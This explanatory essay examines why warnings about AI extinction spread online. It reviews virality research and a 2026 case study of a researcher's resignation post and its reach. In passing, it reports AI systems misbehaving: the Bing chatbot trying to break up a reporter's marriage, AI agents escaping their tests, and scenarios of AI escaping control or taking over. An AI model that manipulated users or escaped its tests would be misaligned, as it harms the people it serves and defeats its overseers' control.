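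Upworthy's readers may differ from a newspaper's, and the tests are more than ten years old. The site's click rates also fell over the period, possibly because its style of headline worked best while it was new. The 2.3 per cent figure is good evidence that negative wording can attract clicks, but not a reliable estimate of how many clicks it would gain *The Guardian* in 2026.

### Moral and emotional words

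Much of the research on sharing uses Twitter (now X), where researchers can count words and retweets. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They looked for words, such as "hate", that appeared on both a published list of moral words and a list of emotional ones. Each of these moral-emotional words in a tweet was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets (19 per cent for gun control, 17 per cent for same-sex marriage and 24 per cent for climate change). Words on only one list, such as "duty" or "fear", had weaker and less consistent links with retweets.

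Whether tweets with negative or positive words spread further depended on the subject. In tweets about climate change, each negative moral-emotional word was associated with 31 per cent more retweets. In tweets about same-sex marriage, where the mood was mostly favourable, each one was associated with 13 per cent fewer.

Moral-emotional words increased the spread of tweets about gun control and climate change more among the author's political allies than among opponents. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises one explanation, which is that people share such messages to strengthen their group identity, that the words themselves attract attention, and that likes and algorithms amplify both tendencies.

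Unlike the Upworthy result, the 20 per cent figure is a correlation, because nobody assigned the words at random. After a mass shooting, for example, people may write angrier tweets about guns and also retweet more of whatever they see. Tweets with angry words would then get more retweets even if the words themselves made no difference. Brady and colleagues adjusted for several other influences, including the author's follower count and whether the tweet contained a link, but not for everything that might affect both wording and sharing.

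In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced Brady and colleagues' result from the original tweets, then applied the method to six other collections, on subjects including COVID-19, Brexit and the #MeToo movement. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. In one of those two, the COVID-19 tweets, the link disappeared after the researchers made the same adjustments as Brady and colleagues.

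They then tried a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. Tweets with more of these letters were shared more in four of the six collections. In five of the six, the letter count predicted sharing better than moral-emotional words did on their own. These letters don't cause people to share a tweet, so a similar correlation for moral-emotional words can't by itself show that the words cause sharing.

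Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded with much more data in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They repeated the 2017 study with 849,266 new messages, after publicly registering their plan, and found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 15 per cent more shares. They also pooled 27 studies from five independent laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages, and found an increase of 12 per cent, with a margin of error from 6 to 19 per cent. These results are a good answer to the objection that the link appears only in some collections of messages, and they suggest that the original estimate was too high. They don't answer the objection about causes, because the evidence is still correlational.

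Small effects per word can compound into large ones. If each word increases retweets by 20 per cent, three words increase them by about 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728), rather than the 60 per cent that addition would give.

| Estimate | What people did | One word | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy tests, negative words | Clicked | +2.3% | +7% |
| 2017 Twitter study, moral-emotional words | Shared | +20% | +73% |
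| 2025 replication, moral-emotional words | Shared | +15% | +52% |
| 27 pooled studies, moral-emotional words | Shared | +12% | +40% |

At Upworthy's average click rate, three negative words would bring in about 10 more clicks for every 10,000 people who saw the headline. This assumes that the third word helps as much as the first, which is doubtful in a headline of only fifteen words. At the pooled estimate, a tweet that would otherwise average one retweet would average 1.4.

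In experiments, Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional wording raised people's stated intention to share a message, so at least part of the correlation is probably causal. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual shares because saying you would share something has no consequences. In the same experiments, people who shared such messages seemed more committed to their own political side, but also less open-minded and less worth talking to for anyone on the other side.

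### Emotions that make people act

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, asked people to rate the emotions that articles evoked, because an article can upset readers without containing many emotional words. Their software visited the home page of *The New York Times* every fifteen minutes for three months in late 2008 and recorded 6,956 articles, a fifth of which reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Raters scored 2,566 of the articles for anger, anxiety, sadness and awe, among other qualities.

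Articles that evoked anger, anxiety or awe were more likely to reach the list, and those that evoked sadness were less likely to. Berger and Milkman adjusted for where an article had appeared on the home page and for how long, and for how surprising, interesting and useful it was. They think emotions that arouse people make them more ready to act, including by sharing. They also ran experiments that changed the emotion a message evoked, and the results supported their explanation.

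These findings seem to conflict with the Upworthy tests. Anxiety helped articles spread by e-mail, but fear words in headlines reduced clicks. Sadness made articles less likely to be e-mailed, but sad words in headlines increased clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private on whatever interests them but share in public what they want others to see. That is plausible, but the studies also measured emotion differently. The Upworthy study counted words in headlines, while the e-mail study asked people to rate articles. A better test would measure both clicks and shares for the same stories.

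Good news also spreads. Berger and Milkman found that positive articles were shared more overall than negative ones, and Rathje and Van Bavel list similar results for advertisements, scientific findings and tweets about archaeology. *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science* found that each positive word in a tweet mentioning a research article was associated with 7.5 per cent more retweets, while negative words made no clear difference.

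Negativity seems to help messages spread more in politics. *Negativity Spreads More than Positivity on Twitter* reports that negative tweets spread more than positive ones after both good and bad political events, including the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri. AI news could follow either pattern, since it includes science stories, such as the discovery of a drug with AI, and stories closer to politics, such as companies gambling with people's lives.

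### Novelty and familiarity

The best-known evidence that people share what is new is a 2018 study of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, published in *Science*. They followed about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had judged to be true or false. The false stories were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted, and they also differed more from what users had recently seen. *Posts on central websites need less originality to be noticed* reports that other researchers dispute such findings.

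The 70 per cent figure doesn't apply to predictions of extinction, because fact-checkers can't yet judge them true or false. It is more relevant to stories like the false one that Facebook's researchers had panicked about their chatbots. A false story can more easily be novel, since its author can add whatever detail would be most surprising.

Novelty may not be what makes people share such stories. *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* reports Twitter data consistent with an effect of novelty, but in its experiments people were no more likely to share information that was new to them than information they had already seen. They preferred to share information that agreed with their existing beliefs, which was also the information that surprised them least.

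### Hostility to opponents

*Social media posts that are hostile towards political opponents get more shares*, a British Psychological Society summary, describes research by Steve Rathje and colleagues on tweets and Facebook posts. Part of the research examined hundreds of thousands of posts by liberal and conservative news outlets. Posts with more words referring to political opponents got more shares, and this link seemed stronger than those for other features researchers had studied. In the published paper, each such word was associated with 67 per cent higher odds of a share.

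This is another correlation, and counting references to opponents doesn't separate insults from neutral mentions. The researchers think the posts spread because they appeal to anger and outrage at the other side.

The pattern may also be stronger in the United States than elsewhere. Rathje and Van Bavel cite research from Spain in which affection for one's own party spread better than hatred of others. In Ukraine, hostility to the other side was the better predictor of spread before Russia's full-scale invasion, but solidarity was afterwards.

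### What an AI warning combines

Warnings about AI often combine several of these features. Suppose a researcher leaves Larkmoor and posts this:

> I have just resigned from Larkmoor. There is a 20 per cent chance that the AI we are building will kill everyone by 2032. You have seen this film, and my bosses are gambling that it ends differently.

The post mentions extinction, a very negative subject. Burton and colleagues give "kill" as an example of a moral-emotional word. Readers can be angry with the bosses, and readers who already distrust technology companies may see those bosses as an out-group. The *New York Times* study suggests that people will be more likely to share the post if it makes them anxious or angry. They may not share it if it leaves them sad and resigned.

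The post reports a new event, the resignation, as part of a familiar story. Benj Edwards, a technology journalist quoted by Freethink, argues that people expect AI to take over the world because they grew up with science fiction in which it does. If people mostly share what agrees with their beliefs, that familiarity could help the post spread. The insider's job also gives readers a largely unemotional reason to take the post seriously.

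None of the studies above tested the effect of a deadline or a probability. A date might make the danger feel closer, and "20 per cent" is easy to repeat, but these are guesses. A newspaper could test them the way Upworthy tested its headlines, by randomly assigning readers to see the same warning with or without the date.

Rathje and Van Bavel point out that these features overlap, since moral outrage is negative, arousing, hostile and often directed at an out-group. The sentence about gambling bosses could count as all four, so multiplying their separate effects together would count much of the same reaction several times.

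Messages that dismiss AI risk can have most of the same features. When Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax and its promoters traitors, his posts were at least as moralizing, angry and hostile as the Larkmoor resignation. They also matched what many of his followers already believed about climate change. This research therefore gives little reason to expect alarm about AI to spread better than ridicule, and more reason to expect both to spread better than a careful account of what is uncertain.

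### Direct evidence about AI

Research on engagement with AI news rarely tests how a warning's wording affects its spread. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) instead compares how different groups reacted to the same event. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it said was competitive with the best but much cheaper to train. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most popular in Apple's American store and AI-related shares had plunged. The study tracked posts mentioning DeepSeek in 17 groups on Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. The groups included AI researchers, economists, and activists for and against AI.

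They used a mathematical model adapted from the study of epidemics to separate posts prompted directly by the news from posts prompted by accounts the person followed. The model gives each group a score for how easily discussion passes between its members. Above 1, discussion that starts in the group can grow by itself, and below 1 it dies out unless outside news keeps it going.

Activists for and against AI reacted almost equally to the DeepSeek news itself. In both groups, the rate at which people joined the discussion without prompting from accounts they followed rose to about 110 times its usual level. But discussion spread more easily among supporters, with a score of 1.81 at its peak, than among opponents, with a score of 1.08. About 20 per cent of supporters and 16 per cent of opponents posted about DeepSeek. Economists reacted more strongly to the news, at more than 340 times their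 usual rate, but their score was only 1.03, and 5 per cent of them posted.

These results suggest that the audience matters as well as the message, since the same news spread differently among people with different interests. They do not show which wording works best, because the study counted any post containing the word "DeepSeek", whether it was praise for the AI model, a joke about it or a comment expressing worry about share prices. Discussion of an extinction warning might well spread more easily among AI's opponents. The groups also contained an unusually large share of prominent accounts, and the study's model could not represent people who stopped posting and later returned, so it overestimated how many people took part.

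Freethink collected three anecdotes about alarming AI stories that drew many readers. In February 2023 *The New York Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up reporter Kevin Roose's marriage. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, later called it "one of the most-read stories in New York Times history". Later that year Steve Rose of *The Guardian* tweeted that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Ian Hogarth wrote that his essay on the race to "God-like AI" was the *Financial Times* website's most-read story on the day it appeared.

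Only the *Guardian* anecdote includes a comparison. The two articles appeared in the same newspaper and had opposite themes, which makes the fivefold gap suggestive. But their headlines differed, and the headline on the worst-case article quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that everyone on Earth "could fall over dead in the same second". Home-page placement or links from other sites could also have affected readership. Rose has since deleted the tweet. Hogarth gave no number of readers, and being first on one day does not show how the essay compared with other stories over a longer period.

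The Sydney story is weak evidence about why predictions of catastrophe spread, because it described something that had already happened to a reporter. The reporter's marriage may have interested readers more than any danger to humanity did. The claim about the story's readership also comes from a Microsoft executive, not from the newspaper.

A critic of AI doom coverage chose all three anecdotes, and all three are about stories that succeeded. Newspapers have presumably also published warnings about AI that hardly anyone read, but people don't boast about those. The anecdotes show that some alarming AI stories have been very popular, but not how often alarm makes a story popular.

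### Sharing without liking or believing

A message can get high engagement even if most people don't want to see it. Rathje and Van Bavel call this the paradox of virality. In a representative survey of 511 Americans, people said that divisive and negative content spreads widely on social media, but that accurate, positive and nuanced content should spread instead. Some respondents may have been unwilling to admit what they enjoy. But people can also pay attention to things they would rather avoid, as drivers do when they pass a car crash.

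A small number of very active users can also make a message look more popular than it is. Rathje and Van Bavel cite an estimate that 0.1 per cent of Twitter users share about 80 per cent of the misinformation there. No comparable figure for AI warnings has turned up, but if they spread in a similar way, a large number of shares could come from a few devoted believers or critics.

People may share a message without believing it. Rathje and Van Bavel describe an experiment in which people became worse at judging whether a news headline was accurate after first considering whether members of their own party would like the story. Someone could share the story of the Larkmoor resignation because friends who dislike technology companies would enjoy it, without having thought about whether 20 per cent is a reasonable estimate.

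Sharing can still affect what other people believe. *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes eight studies in which the popularity of posts about a threat to society made the threat seem more serious and led people to express more outrage. A share count includes shares made for any reason, so people who share an AI warning to make fun of it may help convince others that it is true.

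## Why one resignation post drew over 100 million views

The invented resignation from Larkmoor resembles a real one. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. The post had about 169 million views within five days. Better-known people had already left AI companies with similar warnings and reached far fewer readers. The order of events rules out some explanations for the difference, and comparison with other warnings weakens several more.

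### The week of the post

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous datasets. On the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time, he published a thread of seven posts accusing both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought preventing a global race might require something as drastic as a temporary ban on making models more capable, and he urged other researchers to "call for different conditions". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted.

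Colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon within hours. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and gave a numerical estimate of the risk. He also said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under control. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks said he was not speaking for the company. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

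Politicians and broadcasters then picked up the story. On Wednesday, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger, and Fortune (2026) reported that he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. By Thursday, Republican Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg reported that a former Treasury minister in Britain wanted a treaty on superintelligence. Coxon gave interviews to Axios, *TIME*, *Wired* and CBS News, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her Instagram followers to take him seriously.

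Dario Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development that Saturday, and on Sunday told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy, because Amodei's essay ruled out a halt to training. On Monday Donald Trump called the whole idea a hoax.

Most of the views came before Amodei's agreement and Trump's mockery, so neither can explain them. *TIME* reported more than 90 million views in under 24 hours, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported over 150 million on Thursday afternoon. The post had taken less than two days to reach nearly nine-tenths of the 169 million views it had by Sunday morning. Thursday's television interviews can't explain much either, since the post had passed 115 million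 views by the time Axios published its interview on Wednesday.

A post's view count can exceed the number of people who saw it, because X counts a view each time the post appears on a logged-in user's screen. Someone who scrolls past it three times can add three views without reading it. Yet Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, stated that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg wrote of over 100 million accounts. A copy of the post in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, shows 164,000 reposts, or about one for every thousand views.

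### Whose forecast it was

In the sentence journalists quoted most, Coxon described other people's beliefs rather than making his own forecast. He wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The table shows how some outlets reported this.

| Version | Who believes it | What could happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's post | "The people building AI" | AI kills everyone | End of the decade |
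| Common Dreams, headline | People inside the industry | AI kills everyone | This decade |
| Huamani | "Some" people working on AI | AI threatens human life | End of the decade |
| Forlini, headline | Coxon | AI kills everyone | 2030 |
| CBS News, headline | Coxon | AI becomes able to kill everyone | No date |

Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* kept the attribution in its headline, which shows that a headline had room for it. Forlini's headline presented the belief as Coxon's own claim. This was a mild distortion, because Coxon had been one of the people building AI until that day, and the same message ended with his own opinion that no other human activity was as dangerous.

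His own forecast was different because it concerned loss of control, which people might survive, and assumed that nobody acted. He told *TIME*, in an interview republished by The Bhutanese as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that AI escaping human control was the "default trajectory in the next couple of years" and that there was "a decent chance the whole thing goes wrong". The headline of CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) also attributed the warning to him, which was fair because the article accompanied an interview in which he explained his own reasoning.

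The difference matters because outsiders can check a claim about what people believe by asking them. Hubinger, Marks and Benton had supported Coxon's claim by Thursday. Nobody can check in 2026 whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, so a reader who reads this as Coxon's own prediction has to judge it by his credentials. The political scientist Ian Bremmer did this when he expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definitive "after six weeks on the job".

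Reports disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, but according to TechSpot he joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. He had worked on AI models since 2023, and he didn't need long experience to report what his colleagues told him.

The post overstated how many people held the belief. "The people building AI" suggests nearly all of them, yet in his next message Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and he told *TIME* that some of his colleagues there were in it "just for money". The three colleagues who backed him all worked on safety at Anthropic, so they don't represent the industry. Huamani's "some" is therefore probably closer to the truth than Coxon's wording, but it still distorts his post by reporting a weaker claim than he made.

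Several outlets avoided the problem by choosing another phrase. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) used a judgement that was plainly Coxon's. Nolan did the same, as did Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon's complaint was that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, and Stanciuc explained that Coxon had not claimed the work was fake.

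### The backlash

Critics objected first to the lack of evidence. Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and asked for specific instances of negligence. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing that was not already public. Krietzberg was right, although the headlines of Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, both called Coxon a whistleblower. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its rivals, but feared it would have to cut corners later.

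Forlini made the same complaint about evidence and added that Coxon had failed to say what anyone should do. The second criticism is less fair, because Coxon's messages mentioned the temporary ban and agreements between American companies to slow down, and he told *TIME* that companies should at least agree not to speed up AI's improvement of itself. But Forlini was right that Coxon gave ordinary readers nothing to do.

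Others suspected that Coxon had an ulterior motive. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, which weakens the charge that he was marketing the company. Forlini thought the timing shielded him from such criticism altogether, but Axios reported that Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI.

The colleagues' replies angered some people more than the post did. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, published the next day, Newport argued that the danger came from one narrow kind of system. In such a system, an ordinary program repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer. It runs for days without supervision and has hacking tools and few safety checks. Newport wanted companies to stop building these systems, which he thought would cost them almost nothing. But the headline misreports Hubinger, who had described an outcome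 he feared. A threat implies intent, and the article itself refers to companies setting off such a weapon by accident.

Some critics treated the spread of the warning as a sign of irrational fear. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called the claim "absolutely preposterous" and tried to explain why people get drawn into believing it. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, recalled that he and some friends once ran into a packed computer room as a student prank, shouting that a virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and fled, and the pranksters could not calm them down. The story is good evidence that a false alarm can spread fast, but a true alarm might have spread just as fast.

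### Earlier resignations

Lichtenberg compared Coxon's post with earlier ones by Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. Leike led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence until May 2024, and Sharma worked on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026.

| Author | Date | Best-known line | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
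| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Companies are "gambling with our lives" | Over 150 million in under two days, 169 million in five |

The figures for Leike and Sharma are less certain than the one for Coxon. paddo gives almost the same numbers but relies on *Fortune* elsewhere in the same post, so this is probably not an independent check. Lichtenberg's article also misdates Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, and *Fortune* discloses that its journalists used generative AI for research on it. Even so, fairly large errors would not close the gap. If Leike's post had 20 million views, Coxon's would still have had more than eight times as many.

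Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, which is too strong. Leike's complaint was largely about OpenAI's priorities, and TIME reports that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Many people could have read this as a workplace dispute, whereas Coxon told readers that the people making AI thought it could kill them.

A twenty-eightfold difference may have a small cause, because sharing compounds. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and their shares bring in 900 more, whose shares bring in 810 more, and so on. The total approaches 10,000. If people share the post just 10 per cent more often, the first 1,000 bring in 990, and the total approaches 100,000. A slightly more frightening sentence or a slightly more anxious public could therefore multiply a post's audience several times over.

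### Possible causes

paddo doubts that the message explains the reach, since safety researchers had been resigning with the same warning for two years, and credits the insiders who confirmed it. A resignation is one person's word, but when the head of alignment science agrees in public, it is much harder to dismiss. Axios likewise wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" with Hubinger's reply, which many people took for either a blunder or a calculated piece of marketing. His reply came early enough to have had this effect. X could test the idea by comparing hourly views from before and after the reply, but no such figures are public.

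Endorsement by insiders had not been enough to attract this much attention before. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed a letter asking for help in pacing AI development, but it received far less attention. A request for tools to pace development is much drier than a colleague's admission that AI could kill all humans, so the endorsement may have needed the blunt wording.

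Coxon told *Wired* that the post's reach was "basically a question of timing" and pointed to the AI agents that had recently escaped from their tests. Lambert (2026) also credits timing in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He argues that earlier warnings had failed to catch on for years, but that by September people had become receptive, mainly because of the attack on Hugging Face and AI's sudden success at famous mathematical problems. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), who want AI development stopped, describe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* a run of incidents from May onwards and further revelations in August that made the attack look worse.

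This explains well why people were readier to listen in September than when Leike or Sharma resigned, but not why they listened to Coxon in particular. In an essay published two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki called the race towards self-improving AI risky and favoured slowing down. He was far more senior than Coxon and wrote for the same worried public, yet Forlini thinks Coxon's message may have been the first AI warning to break into the mainstream.

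Lichtenberg thinks hostility to data centres best explains the post's spread. Polls showed the public evenly split on data centres until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 64 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey did not think building them rapidly was a good thing, and 77 per cent worried about electricity prices. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, had moved to restrict them. People who already resented AI companies may have been quicker to believe the worst of them.

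But people can resent their power bills without fearing extinction, and no one has surveyed the people who shared Coxon's post to find out whether they opposed data centres. The polls are also American, while X has users all over the world. The explanation fits the politicians better, because a senator takes little political risk in attacking AI companies when most voters dislike data centres, regardless of his views on superintelligence.

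X's algorithms must have played some part, because its main feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow and favours those that attract reactions. Sharma's post got about 200 views per repost, based on Lichtenberg's figures, compared with about 1,000 for Coxon's. The feed may therefore have pushed Coxon's post well beyond the followers of people who shared it. Or the difference may arise because any post with a huge audience reaches many people who have little interest in the subject and don't repost it. Only X has the records that could distinguish between these explanations.

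Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, saw "what appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. There was some preparation. According to paddo, the *Journal* published its interview 18 minutes before the thread appeared, and three accounts that follow AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo regards this as an ordinary press embargo. *Obsolete* counters that no fake grassroots campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because if one could, "the AI industry would have a much better image". Planning could have given the post a good start, which matters when early shares lead to more, but it could not have made millions of strangers care.

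Finally, chance plays a part. An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, published in 2006, showed how much it can matter. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The researchers divided the rest into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. One song that came 26th among the visitors who chose independently came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but the order of the rest depended largely on luck.

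Coxon's post appeared only once, so nobody can know how it would have done if the same week were repeated. Most plausibly, the summer's incidents made people receptive, the post's blunt wording and Hubinger's reply gave it an advantage, and sharing and the feed multiplied that advantage. Luck probably decided whether it got 20 million views or 169 million.

### Availability cascades

Lichtenberg also mentions the availability cascade, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in 1999. In a cascade, a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, so more of them repeat it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

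Kuran and Sunstein describe two pressures that keep the process going. One is informational: people who know little about a subject reasonably assume that others have grounds for what they say. The other is reputational: people may repeat a claim, or keep quiet about their doubts, to avoid disapproval. Activists and companies can deliberately set off a cascade by publicising a striking case. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste. They argue that alarm about it in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence of harm to residents and helped produce an expensive national law on cleaning up waste sites.

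Parts of the Coxon case fit this description. Each escaped AI agent gave people an example to remember, and each interview repeated the claim to people who had missed it. The reputational part is harder to apply, because pressure seems to have worked in both directions. Coxon wrote that executives softened their language in the press "to sound sensible" while admitting their fear in private. If so, the fear of looking foolish had discouraged people from making the claim, and his post made it easier to say aloud. paddo quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal a view they had hidden once they see others do so.

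### How a crowd can copy a mistake

An information cascade can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody fears disapproval. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a simple model of this in 1992. Suppose people decide one after another whether a claim is true, and it starts with a 50 per cent chance of being true. Each person has one private piece of evidence, or signal, that is right 60 per cent of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not the signals behind those choices.

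The first person follows their own signal. If the second person's signal disagrees with the first person's choice, the two cancel out, and we can assume the second person follows their own signal. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals.

Now suppose both of them chose "true" but the third person's signal points to "false". One of the two earlier signals cancels the third person's own, which leaves a single signal in favour of "true". That signal is right 60 per cent of the time, so the third person should ignore their own evidence and copy. They would also have chosen "true" if their signal had agreed, so the fourth person learns nothing new from their choice. The fourth person is in the same position as the third and should copy too, as should everyone afterwards.

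The crowd can easily settle on the wrong answer:

| First two signals | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | Everyone copies the right answer |
| Both wrong | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | Everyone copies the wrong answer |
| One of each | 48% | The signals cancel and the next two people start afresh |

Cascades start only in the first two cases, so about 31 per cent of them go wrong (16 ÷ (16 + 36)). If people whose evidence is tied toss a coin instead of trusting their own signal, the share rises to about 37 per cent.

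The cascade is wrong less often than one person alone, who errs 40 per cent of the time, but it does far worse than the crowd could, because a million people can agree on the basis of only two people's evidence. If 101 people instead wrote down their signals in secret and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time.

Sharing a post differs from this model. People in the model choose the answer they think is true, whereas people on X share posts to mock them or to please friends. Everyone in the model also sees every earlier choice, including refusals. X shows how many people reposted Coxon but not how many read the post and moved on unconvinced, so agreement looks more common than it is. The feed also selects which posts each person sees, and people can add to a post's view count without making any choice.

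Signals also differ in quality. Hubinger had worked on the problem for years, so he was not copying strangers, and someone with strong evidence of their own can start or break a cascade. But his agreement and Marks's were not fully independent signals, since they worked for the same company and had seen much of the same evidence. The backlash also differs from the model, in which nobody departs from a cascade once it begins. Newport, Lorenz and many others saw the crowd's view and disagreed with it.

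All the causes described above could have spread a false warning as easily as a true one, so the post's reach is evidence neither for nor against what Coxon wrote. If one in a thousand true warnings and one in a thousand false warnings got 100 million views, learning that a warning had got that many would not change the odds that it was true. Supporters who cite the number as proof and critics who cite it as a sign of panic both mistakenly treat reach as evidence about the claim. The replies from Anthropic's staff are evidence of what some insiders believe, regardless of how many people read them.

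### Two other viral texts

Two earlier texts provide a rough test of these explanations. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a long scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over its own development. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In February 2026, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, posted an essay on X titled "Something Big Is Happening". He compared the moment to the weeks before the Covid lockdowns and warned that AI had already taken over much of his own job and would soon do the same to other office jobs. The essay had tens of millions of views within days.

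"AI 2027" and Shumer's warning both appeared before the attack on Hugging Face, so an incident like that can't be necessary for a warning to go viral. "AI 2027" also came out ten months before American opinion turned against data centres. Shumer did not work at a leading laboratory, and his warning spread without a laboratory's head of alignment science having to confirm it. This counts against paddo's view that such warnings spread because insiders agree with them.

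Shumer and Sharma posted on the same platform in the same month, when the public was in the same mood, but Shumer's audience was tens of times larger. Neither data centres nor recent incidents can explain that gap. Shumer wrote in plain language about readers' own jobs and advised them on what to do, while Sharma wrote that the world was in peril. Subject and wording may therefore matter more than the Coxon case suggests, though luck could also have produced the gap. Shumer's post also shows that a warning about AI can reach a very large audience without being mainly about extinction.

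"AI 2027" spread through its own website, podcasts and newspaper articles, so no single count can be compared with the figures from X. JD Vance, the American vice-president, indicated in May 2025 that he had read it. Coxon told *TIME* that the AI Futures Project inspired him and that he hoped to do similar work after leaving Anthropic.

Its title had a similar problem to Forlini's headline. Someone who knew only the title could easily think the authors had predicted that the developments they described would all happen in 2027. The authors later explained that 2027 had been the single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

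## What the coverage does to readers' beliefs

A post can spread widely without changing what readers believe. Critics of AI coverage worry most that warnings of extinction distract people from AI's present harms. The best-known statement of this distraction hypothesis is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

The hypothesis could be true of some groups and false of others. Readers might worry less about biased software, legislators might drop a bill on it, or foundations might fund something else. The best evidence so far is about readers.

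### Price's reply to *Nature*

*Nature* called the warnings "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. It also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the editors had overlooked a basic principle of risk management. Price co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he had a stake in the argument too.

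The worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors examine many people with harmless chest pain to avoid missing one heart attack. Criminal courts lean the other way, accepting that some guilty people will be acquitted to avoid convicting an innocent person. One way to apply the principle is to multiply the harm by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which most people would think worth some attention.

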